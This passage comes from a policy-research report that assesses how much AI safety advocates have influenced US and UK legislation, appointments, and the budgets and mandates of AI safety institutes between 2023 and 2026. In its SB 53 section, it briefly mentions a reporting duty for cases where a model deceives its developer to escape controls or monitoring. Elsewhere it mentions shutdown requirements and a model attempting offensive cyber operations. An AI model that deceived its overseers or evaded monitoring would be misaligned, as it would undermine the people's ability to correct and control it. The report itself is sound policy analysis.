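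Safety advocates may also have shaped SB 53 much earlier, through the companies' own policies. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as putting AI companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in 2023, and METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, publicly promoted the idea that year. Comparing SB 53 with advocates' model bills would not detect any such influence, because the idea reached the legislature as established industry practice.

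The final round of changes is easier to attribute to opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted amendments. The analysis doesn't identify which organisation asked for each change.

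The 15-day deadline was already in the bill when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it in July, before the last round of negotiations in September. Researchers who compared only SB 1047 and the final SB 53 might have attributed the change to those negotiations.

One provision that survived reflects concerns particular to AI safety researchers. SB 53 requires a company to report when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Most other incidents are reportable only if they cause actual harm. Few people outside AI safety were worried about models deceiving their developers, so this clause is better evidence of the advocates' intellectual influence than the general duty to publish a protocol.

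Votes and lists of supporters are poor guides to the substance of the bill. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the requirement for companies to publish safety frameworks. The Senate Rules Committee's September analysis lists 48 supporters and eight opponents. The supporters include AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, along with unions, children's advocates and the California Democratic Party. The list includes both "Safe AI Future" and "Secure Ai Future", which may be the same organisation.

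That analysis also reprints a letter in which supporters say the attorney general could change which companies the law covers, although Wiener had already removed this power from the bill. A researcher who relied on the letter to describe the bill would credit the advocates with a provision they had lost.

SB 53 gave the advocates considerably more than they had after the veto, when there was no state law, but much less than SB 1047 would have. They remained listed as sponsors of the bill throughout.

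### New York's RAISE Act

New York had a similar fight over the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes took through the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it in the next session, as New York practice allows. The text she signed is the bill as the legislature passed it and doesn't contain the compromise, so a researcher has to compare it with the agreed amendments.

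| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
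| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The agreed version's revenue test and $1 million penalty for a first violation match those in California's SB 53. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and would create a common standard for the two states. The similarity was partly a sign of the advocates' losses, because she used California's weaker law as a model for softening New York's. A researcher using text-matching software would find strong similarities between the two texts and might conclude instead that a single network of advocates had written both.

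The 72-hour deadline is better evidence of what they kept, because it comes from the bill that Bores and Gounardes passed and is much stricter than the 15 days allowed under California's SB 53. The new office also goes beyond SB 53.

### California's laws of 2026

In September 2026, LaCasse reported that Newsom had recently signed two more AI safety laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and aims to stop unregistered firms from selling certain audits.

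The idea behind SB 813 goes back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, later promoted a version of it in California and sponsored SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill originally offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which an AI company might want whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

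Fathom isn't clearly an AI safety advocate under the narrow definition, because its aims go well beyond catastrophic risk. Hadfield could count under the middle definition as an academic who publicly pressed for safety regulation. Clark counts under the broad definition if we treat his proposal as a request from OpenAI for binding rules.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 and chaired the committee that added independent audits to SB 53 in July 2025. As a legislator, she doesn't count as an advocate, so crediting advocates with AB 1405 would require evidence that a group gave her the idea or won votes for it.

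Auditing had been part of the advocates' agenda since SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and given the state power to regulate auditors. The return of auditing in 2026 is consistent with the advocates' influence, but people who worry about discrimination in hiring or lending also want independent audits of AI, and firms that sell audits have a commercial interest in them. AB 1405 also controls who can sell audits, which is different from requiring frontier developers to buy them.

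LaCasse notes that neither law includes a "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. SB 1047 had one, and Ted Lieu was still calling for one in federal legislation in September 2026. A shutdown requirement is a more distinctive sign of safety advocates' influence than an auditing requirement, because fewer other groups ask for it.

### Bills in Congress

Federal bills are harder to trace because Congress doesn't officially record outside sponsors as California does. A researcher has to look for evidence in published proposals, endorsements, interviews with staff or distinctive provisions.

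Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills up to 3 August 2026, describes a bill that overlaps with what some safety advocates want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that met several conditions. These included that the government would review and approve AI products before their release, that workers would benefit from AI's economic gains, and that new data centres would not raise consumers' energy costs or harm the environment.

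The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter called for a moratorium on training if companies wouldn't pause voluntarily. The bill would instead stop construction, and its government reviews would cover health, privacy and civil rights as well as safety. Unions and environmental groups could have inspired most of the bill. Its overlap with the letter shows that safety advocates might support it, but is little evidence that they wrote it.

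### Public comments on federal rules

Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. This should make influence easier to trace than in Congress, because a researcher can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) provide some of the data for such a comparison in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten agencies, and used AI models to extract the sources that commenters cited.

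The researchers began with 13,698 comments but removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. Removing duplicates and unusable files left 2,664, of which 709 came from businesses, the largest group. The results therefore describe detailed submissions, mostly from organisations, and can't show how agencies respond to large numbers of short letters.

In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, while civil society groups and universities cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 55% of these citations.

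Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. They note that companies have other advantages, including lobbying and media coverage. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who broaden the evidence available to regulators. This is doubtful, because a group can cite many kinds of evidence and still argue for a single policy, and the study doesn't record which policies the comments supported.

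The citation average also doesn't separate AI safety advocates from other civil society groups. If an AI safety institute cites 50 papers about loss of control and a civil liberties group cites 50 court cases about surveillance, both count toward the same average. Someone could reclassify the commenters using the narrow, middle and broad definitions, but the average would still measure what advocates told regulators, not what regulators did.

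Tran and colleagues say they can't test whether the evidence affected regulators, partly because many of the proceedings haven't led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment to show a court that they considered it, even if they rejected it.

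## Appointments of AI risk researchers to government posts

Agencies can cite outsiders' advice and then ignore it, so advocates may do better if a sympathetic expert works inside the agency. Governments usually announce senior appointments, which makes them easy to count, but an appointment can have several explanations. A minister who hires a specialist in catastrophic risk may need rare technical skills, or may have been lobbied by the specialist's allies. The minister may also have been worried already and wanted someone who agreed. If so, the appointment changed little, though advocates may have caused the worry years earlier.

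To compare cases, a researcher can record five facts about each one:

- Previous affiliation: where the person worked before. The current employer is no help, because officials speak for the government.
- Formal power: 1 for advising or drafting, 2 for running a team or programme, and 3 for making binding decisions.
- Appointer: who chose the person, and what that official already thought about AI.
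- Time served: how long the person held the post with its duties intact.
- Decisions: what the government did differently because this person held the post.

### Paul Christiano and the US institute

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests, and had started the testing project that became METR. Before that he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

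A month earlier, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the plan because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, and VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had made the threat. Raimondo appointed him anyway, and no wave of resignations seems to have followed.

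The same article contains evidence for more than one explanation of the appointment. Christiano's selection reportedly came directly from Raimondo, and one source said that officials had rushed it through, which would fit a favour to well-connected advocates. But Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Biden's order set tight deadlines, which required fast hiring. The order also required the institute to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for which he called Christiano "extremely qualified". Few people outside the AI companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so Raimondo might well have chosen Christiano even if no advocate had spoken to her.

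Christiano was one of seven leaders (14%) at the US AI Safety Institute, although he had the job that mattered most to the advocates. ANSI's *Advancing AI Initiatives, Secretary of Commerce Announces Key Executive Leadership* (2024) covers the first two, Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House and Tabassi from NIST itself. Raimondo added the other five in April. Two came from other government offices, two from universities, and only Christiano from an AI safety organisation.

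### Britain and the two leaders' advisers

British advocates seem to have done better. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the UK's AI Safety Institute. Two months earlier Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that companies must slow down the race to "God-like AI", so the government knew his views when it appointed him. Hogarth is hard to classify, because he was neither a scientist nor a campaigner and had holdings in companies building the most capable models, which he agreed to sell.

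Several of the institute's early scientists came from AI safety work. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led alignment research at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked at OpenAI. Hiring this team is the decision most clearly traceable to Hogarth, since a chair without his contacts might have struggled to recruit such people on civil service pay. But the institute's first director, Oliver Ilott, was a career official from the prime minister's office.

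In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described researchers affiliated with effective altruism as largely dominating Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave no count of them. The description fits the institute's research staff better than it fits the ministers and officials who would have had to propose a law on frontier models, which Britain did not have.

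Matt Clifford, a start-up investor and Downing Street adviser, helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. He then wrote a plan for economic growth through AI for Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, and advised Starmer until the summer of 2025. His work changed with the government's priorities, which suggests that he was carrying them out at least as much as setting them. Leung succeeded him as the prime minister's AI adviser, a more prominent post than any the US government offered someone from AI safety work that year. But by July 2026, ControlAI's British campaign still had not won official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

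Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI in Biden's White House, had worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. That money links Buchanan to the AI safety network, but he was best known for his work on cybersecurity. The connection is clearer for Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, whom Politico called a luminary of the effective altruist community. Matheny oversaw technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, left to run RAND, and in September 2023 also became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

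### The Horizon fellows

Junior staff rarely appear in official announcements, yet they draft bills and brief the people who vote on them. Politico's investigation, which was mostly about such staff, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for staff in this way, and other organisations, such as TechCongress, also do so.

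Horizon fellows worked in offices with influence over AI policy, whether or not by design. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who hosted the Insight Forums with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on two congressional committees. Photographs showed at least two fellows at the Insight Forum that September, but a count of the guests would miss them because they attended as Senate staff.

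Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

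The offices played down the fellows' importance. Young's office said that its biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and Heinrich's said that its fellow always worked under senior aides. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired full-time, had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. These denials are weak evidence because politicians dislike looking as if their staff control them. By contrast, Fortune (2023) wrote days after Politico's investigation appeared that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", although Politico had documented where they worked, not what they had changed.

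If offices choose their own fellows, senators who already care about AI are more likely to want one. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were leading the Senate's work on AI, so they would probably have been more active than their colleagues even without fellows. A fairer comparison would be with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. On catastrophic risk, the three senators' roadmap of May 2024 mostly recommended more study. It might have been even weaker without the fellows, but it does not suggest that AI safety advocates had captured the Senate.

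The fellowship may matter more over a longer period. Open Philanthropy planned placements of six or 12 months, with a possible second term, for people who might have no policy experience. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, reports that every fellow who had finished stayed in policy or public service. That suggests the programme is good at starting careers. The figure covers only fellows who completed the programme, and it does not show what they wanted from policy or whether they got it.

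### After January 2025

Trump's return quickly changed who advised the White House on AI. His AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Kelly left the institute in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) told its staff.

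In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had done well-known alignment research and had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department selected somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded, and an official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he lasted four days. Because these accounts differ, a researcher could record his time in post as four days or as zero.

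Anthropic was in its own dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Meanwhile Christiano, whose links to effective altruism had been in the news for two years, still worked at the same agency and had become a senior technical adviser by September 2026. The contrast suggests that Burns was hurt more by working for Anthropic than by his field of research, and that this was not a general purge of AI safety people. Christiano's lower rank may also have protected him.

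Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department had not described it that way in April. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) described Raman as acting head in September.

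By then the agency had been renamed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It remains the industry's main point of contact in government. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists all six teams as not hiring, so there were no open posts for advocates who hoped to place more researchers there.

Power over AI policy was also shifting to other officials. Sacks had left for a presidential advisory council, and Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June, according to the Miami Herald's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four officials, none of whom came from AI safety work. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) describes the force's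 task as coordinating the government's engagement with AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists the other leaders as Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, and notes that the force has no statutory authority.

| Person and post | Earlier work | Appointer | Power | Time in post | Decision traced to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, US institute | Alignment Research Center, OpenAI | Raimondo | 2, later 1 | Since April 2024 | None documented |
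| Burns, CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Commerce Department | 2 | Four days at most | None |
| Fall, CAISI | Energy Department, MITRE | Commerce Department | 2 | Three months | None documented |
| Hogarth, UK institute | Technology investing | Sunak | 2 | From June 2023 | Recruited the research team |
| Leung, Downing Street | Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI | Starmer | 1 | From 2025 | None documented |
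| Sacks, White House | Venture capital | Trump | 1 | January 2025 to early 2026 | Push to override state AI laws |

The power scores do not reliably reflect influence. Sacks scores only 1 because he was an adviser, but the president listened to him. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had worked with Sacks and Krishnan to influence Congress and push for federal preemption of state AI laws. Fall, by contrast, ran an entire agency but had little visible effect.

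### Comparing the advocates with everyone else

Nobody seems to have counted AI appointments by background across the two administrations, so there is no proper base rate. The prominent cases suggest that investors did much better than AI safety researchers at getting posts after January 2025. Besides Sacks and Krishnan, these investors include Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who is one of the leaders of the new force.

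Companies also have a route into government for more junior staff. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the United States Tech Force, which the government's personnel office launched in December 2025 to recruit technologists for two-year terms. Its private partners include Amazon Web Services, Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. If the Horizon fellowship is evidence of the advocates' power, then by the same standard the Tech Force is evidence of the companies' power, although the government chose to set up the programme and pays its recruits.

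The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence, and its choice of subjects shows why watchdogs' lists are a poor source of base rates. The official it profiles under "AI Villains", Andrew Mapes of the Pentagon's AI office, has spent most of his career in state and federal government and two years at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Most people in AI posts may have similar backgrounds. If so, advocates and investors are competing for a small number of visible jobs, and each side's share of those jobs could change sharply after a single election.

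Civil-rights advocates had their best-known success before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worries about discrimination by existing AI systems, co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* for a sympathetic White House, though the document was not binding. A year later he told Politico that Open Philanthropy was "planting various people in various places". Nobody on the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 leadership team came directly from a civil-rights group, though Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was responsible for consulting civil society.

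People also move from government into AI safety work. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced that Isaac Harris, a former adviser to the defense secretary on Chinese technology, would run the center's new institute on national security. Such a move may give advocates better contacts, but it is not evidence of whether Harris favoured their policies while in office.

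### Whether the person made a difference

An appointee may hold a post without being free to do all of its work. On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says he is still an adviser at CAISI but will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Raimondo had hired him to design and run such evaluations, so he has given up the core of his original job, but a count of AI safety researchers in government would still include him.

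Christiano's views on AI risk had not softened. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and calls for domestic and international coordination. The Trump administration therefore had an adviser who shared the advocates' central fear in the same month that it was denouncing effective altruism. But no public evidence links his advice to a decision by either administration.

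Officials with no background in AI safety sometimes did more than the researchers appointed to government posts. Axios reported in June 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with the company. This happened within two months of Burns's removal. The model's abilities seem to have influenced the White House more than any appointee had. An indicator based on appointments would have wrongly suggested that concern about AI risk was losing influence.

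Appointments can also hurt the advocates politically. In December 2023, two months after Politico's investigation appeared, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST about a planned grant connected with the new institute. VentureBeat reported that the complaint centred on RAND, whose ties to effective altruism had become a liability. The lawmakers' stated objection was the lack of transparency and open competition, so they might have written the same letter about any favoured grantee. Still, when reporters uncover discreet placements, opponents can use them to criticise the network behind them.

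The US institute's repeated changes of leadership offer a rough test of how much individuals mattered. Kelly, Fall and Raman had different backgrounds and served two very different presidents, yet leading companies still volunteer their most capable models for testing before release, according to NIST. Christiano may have helped build a practice that outlasted his involvement. Or the companies and the security agencies may have wanted the tests all along, in which case almost any competent head would have run them. Internal records of who proposed each test, and whether the results led a company to delay a release, would help distinguish these explanations.

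## Funding and mandates of government AI safety institutes

Governments rarely publish records of who proposed a particular test, but they do publish budgets. Budgets are an attractive indicator because they express a decision as a number every year. Money spent on an AI safety institute can't be spent on anything else, so funding should be better evidence of a government's priorities than a speech.

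That argument is weaker when the sum is small. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This was about 0.5% of the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so Congress sacrificed very little to fund it. The cuts NIST proposed to other programmes are more informative. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested 32% less for quantum technology and 35% less for biotechnology, and AI was the only programme it proposed to expand.

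### Money announced, appropriated and spent

In April 2023 the British government under Rishi Sunak promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, but gave no annual breakdown. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers said they would keep its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated it £66 million for 2025–26.

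Funding fell by 38% in real terms if the taskforce had one year to spend its £100 million, and rose by 23% if it had two. These figures assume that prices rose by 7% between 2023–24 and 2025–26, which would make £66 million in 2025–26 worth about £62 million in 2023–24 prices. The department may not have spent all the money it allocated. The National Audit Office (2025) found that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, though that doesn't show whether the institute underspent.

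The American series looks flat until the 2027 request:

| Institute and period | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, from 2023 | £100 million | Announced |
| UK institute, 2025–26 | £66 million | Allocated |
| US institute, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| US centre, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested |
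| US centre, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a House bill |

An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and a budget request is an even less reliable guide to funding. NIST (2025) requested about $707 million for its main research account in fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $844 million, excluding projects it added itself. The amounts also vary slightly between documents. NIST puts CAISI's existing base at $11 million, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the 2027 request at $28 million. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

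NIST publishes spending and staff figures for its whole AI programme but not for the centre separately, and the programme figures vary considerably depending on the measure used. Obligations are the agency's commitments to pay, such as signed contracts, so they are closer to actual spending than appropriations are.

| NIST's AI programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change, 2025–26 | Change, 2026–27 |
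|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations ($ million) | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | +10% | +30% |
| Obligations ($ million) | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 | +83% | +4% |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 67 | 82 | 111 | +22% | +35% |

NIST committed only three quarters of its 2025 AI appropriation and carried money forward, so its planned obligations jumped in 2026. An advocate could cite the 83% figure to show that the Trump administration was pouring money into AI testing, or the 10% figure to show a modest increase.

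Adjusting budgets for inflation helps only a little. If American prices rose by 3% a year, $10 million in 2026 bought what $9.4 million had bought in 2024. But a general price index doesn't track the cost of testing AI, so an institute whose budget keeps pace with inflation may still be less able to test new models. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that the British institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a test with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do.

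Each institute's share of public AI spending would be another useful measure, but neither the American nor the British government seems to publish a total. The American centre's $10 million was 18% of NIST's AI appropriation in 2026, and the $27 million request would raise that to 37%. The $10 million is 0.2% of the $5 billion described in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The British institute's £66 million was 0.5% of DSIT's research budget, and DSIT has since backed a new Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. The $5 billion and £500 million pledges may cover several years, so comparing them with annual budgets probably makes the institutes look smaller than they are.

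### Legal basis and power over companies

Neither institute can force a company to submit a model. The British one is a research organisation inside DSIT, and the American one, CAISI, tests models under voluntary agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American developer had agreed to take part and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on versions with weakened safeguards. DSIT reports that its institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI has apparently managed a similar number on far less money, although an assessment can be anything from a quick check to months of work.

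In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, which Congress had not yet done. The bill's author, Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

The government used much stronger powers elsewhere. According to a letter from lawmakers quoted by CyberScoop, it restricted two Anthropic models over a national security concern that it did not disclose at the time. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and 18 days of closed negotiations followed. No one would have learned of this power from the centre's budget and legal status.

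### How to code the changes of name

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Performance report* explains that the new name reflected the institute's focus on national security risks. The American institute became CAISI that June. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a planned name that kept the word "safety" and a draft press release in which the institute's responsibilities were largely unchanged.

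A researcher who tracks AI safety institutes by name would record that both countries stopped funding them in 2025, whereas one who tracks the organisations themselves would record no interruption. Americans for Responsible Innovation took the second view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, where MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission". The group wants Congress to support the centre, so it had a reason to stress continuity. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI while safety testing continued.

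By March 2026, CAISI's focus areas included spreading American AI through the economy and tracking competition with China (NIST 2026). NIST now also expects the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which few safety advocates would have requested. The centre still tests for dangers that advocates worry about, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But its mandate limits these tests to "demonstrable risks", which could exclude a future loss of control of AI.

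The latest name is even less informative. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. A researcher using a keyword search could mistake this change in wording for new government funding of superintelligence work.

The purpose of a budget can also shift towards catastrophic risk while the amount stays the same. When the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce, it wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own capabilities in foundation models as well as make the models safe. Over the following months, safety became the main purpose. A budget series would not show this change, which may have been the advocates' largest gain in Britain.

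### A test based on published evaluations

Classifying institutes by what they test would be more informative than classifying them by name. A researcher could collect every evaluation an institute published in a year and have two people independently classify each test, for example as loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, political content, or commercial performance. Multiplying the institute's budget by the share of tests that concern catastrophic risk would give a rough estimate of the money devoted to that risk. If the budget grew from $10 million to $27 million while the share fell from 80% to 25% (invented shares), the estimate would fall from $8 million to $6.75 million even though the budget had almost tripled.

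Researchers need a written rule for which cyber tests count as tests for catastrophic risk, because cyber tests can concern anything from ordinary theft to an attack on a power grid. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Many advocates would count this as a test for catastrophic risk, and so would many officials whose main concern was China.

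The shares can also change because an institute publishes less. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models. If CAISI did stop, s would rise even without the centre doing more work on catastrophic risk.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some results for Chinese models still came out, including those for Kimi K3 in July and a NIST assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June. A researcher relying on published reports might conclude that the centre had lost interest in American models, when it may have been testing them privately. Researchers should therefore treat unpublished evaluations as missing data rather than count them as zero.

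NIST proposed to judge the 2027 increase by the number of reports the centre published. It expected eight in the first year with the extra money and four without it. Of the $16 million it requested, $11 million was for rapid testing and $5 million for research and publishing evaluations, including the promotion of AI that protects "free speech and American values". It also planned 34 new posts, including two for specialists in offensive hacking.

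### The voluntary framework and the accord

The publishing halt came while officials were carrying out an executive order that Trump signed in June. The order created a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

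Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order told officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security to develop the tests and design the framework. It did not give the centre a larger role, although pre-release testing was already the centre's job. The centre's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, and the tests that decide which models count as "covered" are classified. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

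The White House also kept the framework itself from the public (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release them for download, and doesn't clearly define a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to The Next Web, while safety advocates were still waiting to see it. More than two dozen advocates then signed a letter asking for details, an effort that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead, according to LaCasse. The advocates had long wanted governments to test models before release, so they got part of what they wanted, but they probably had little say in the framework's details.

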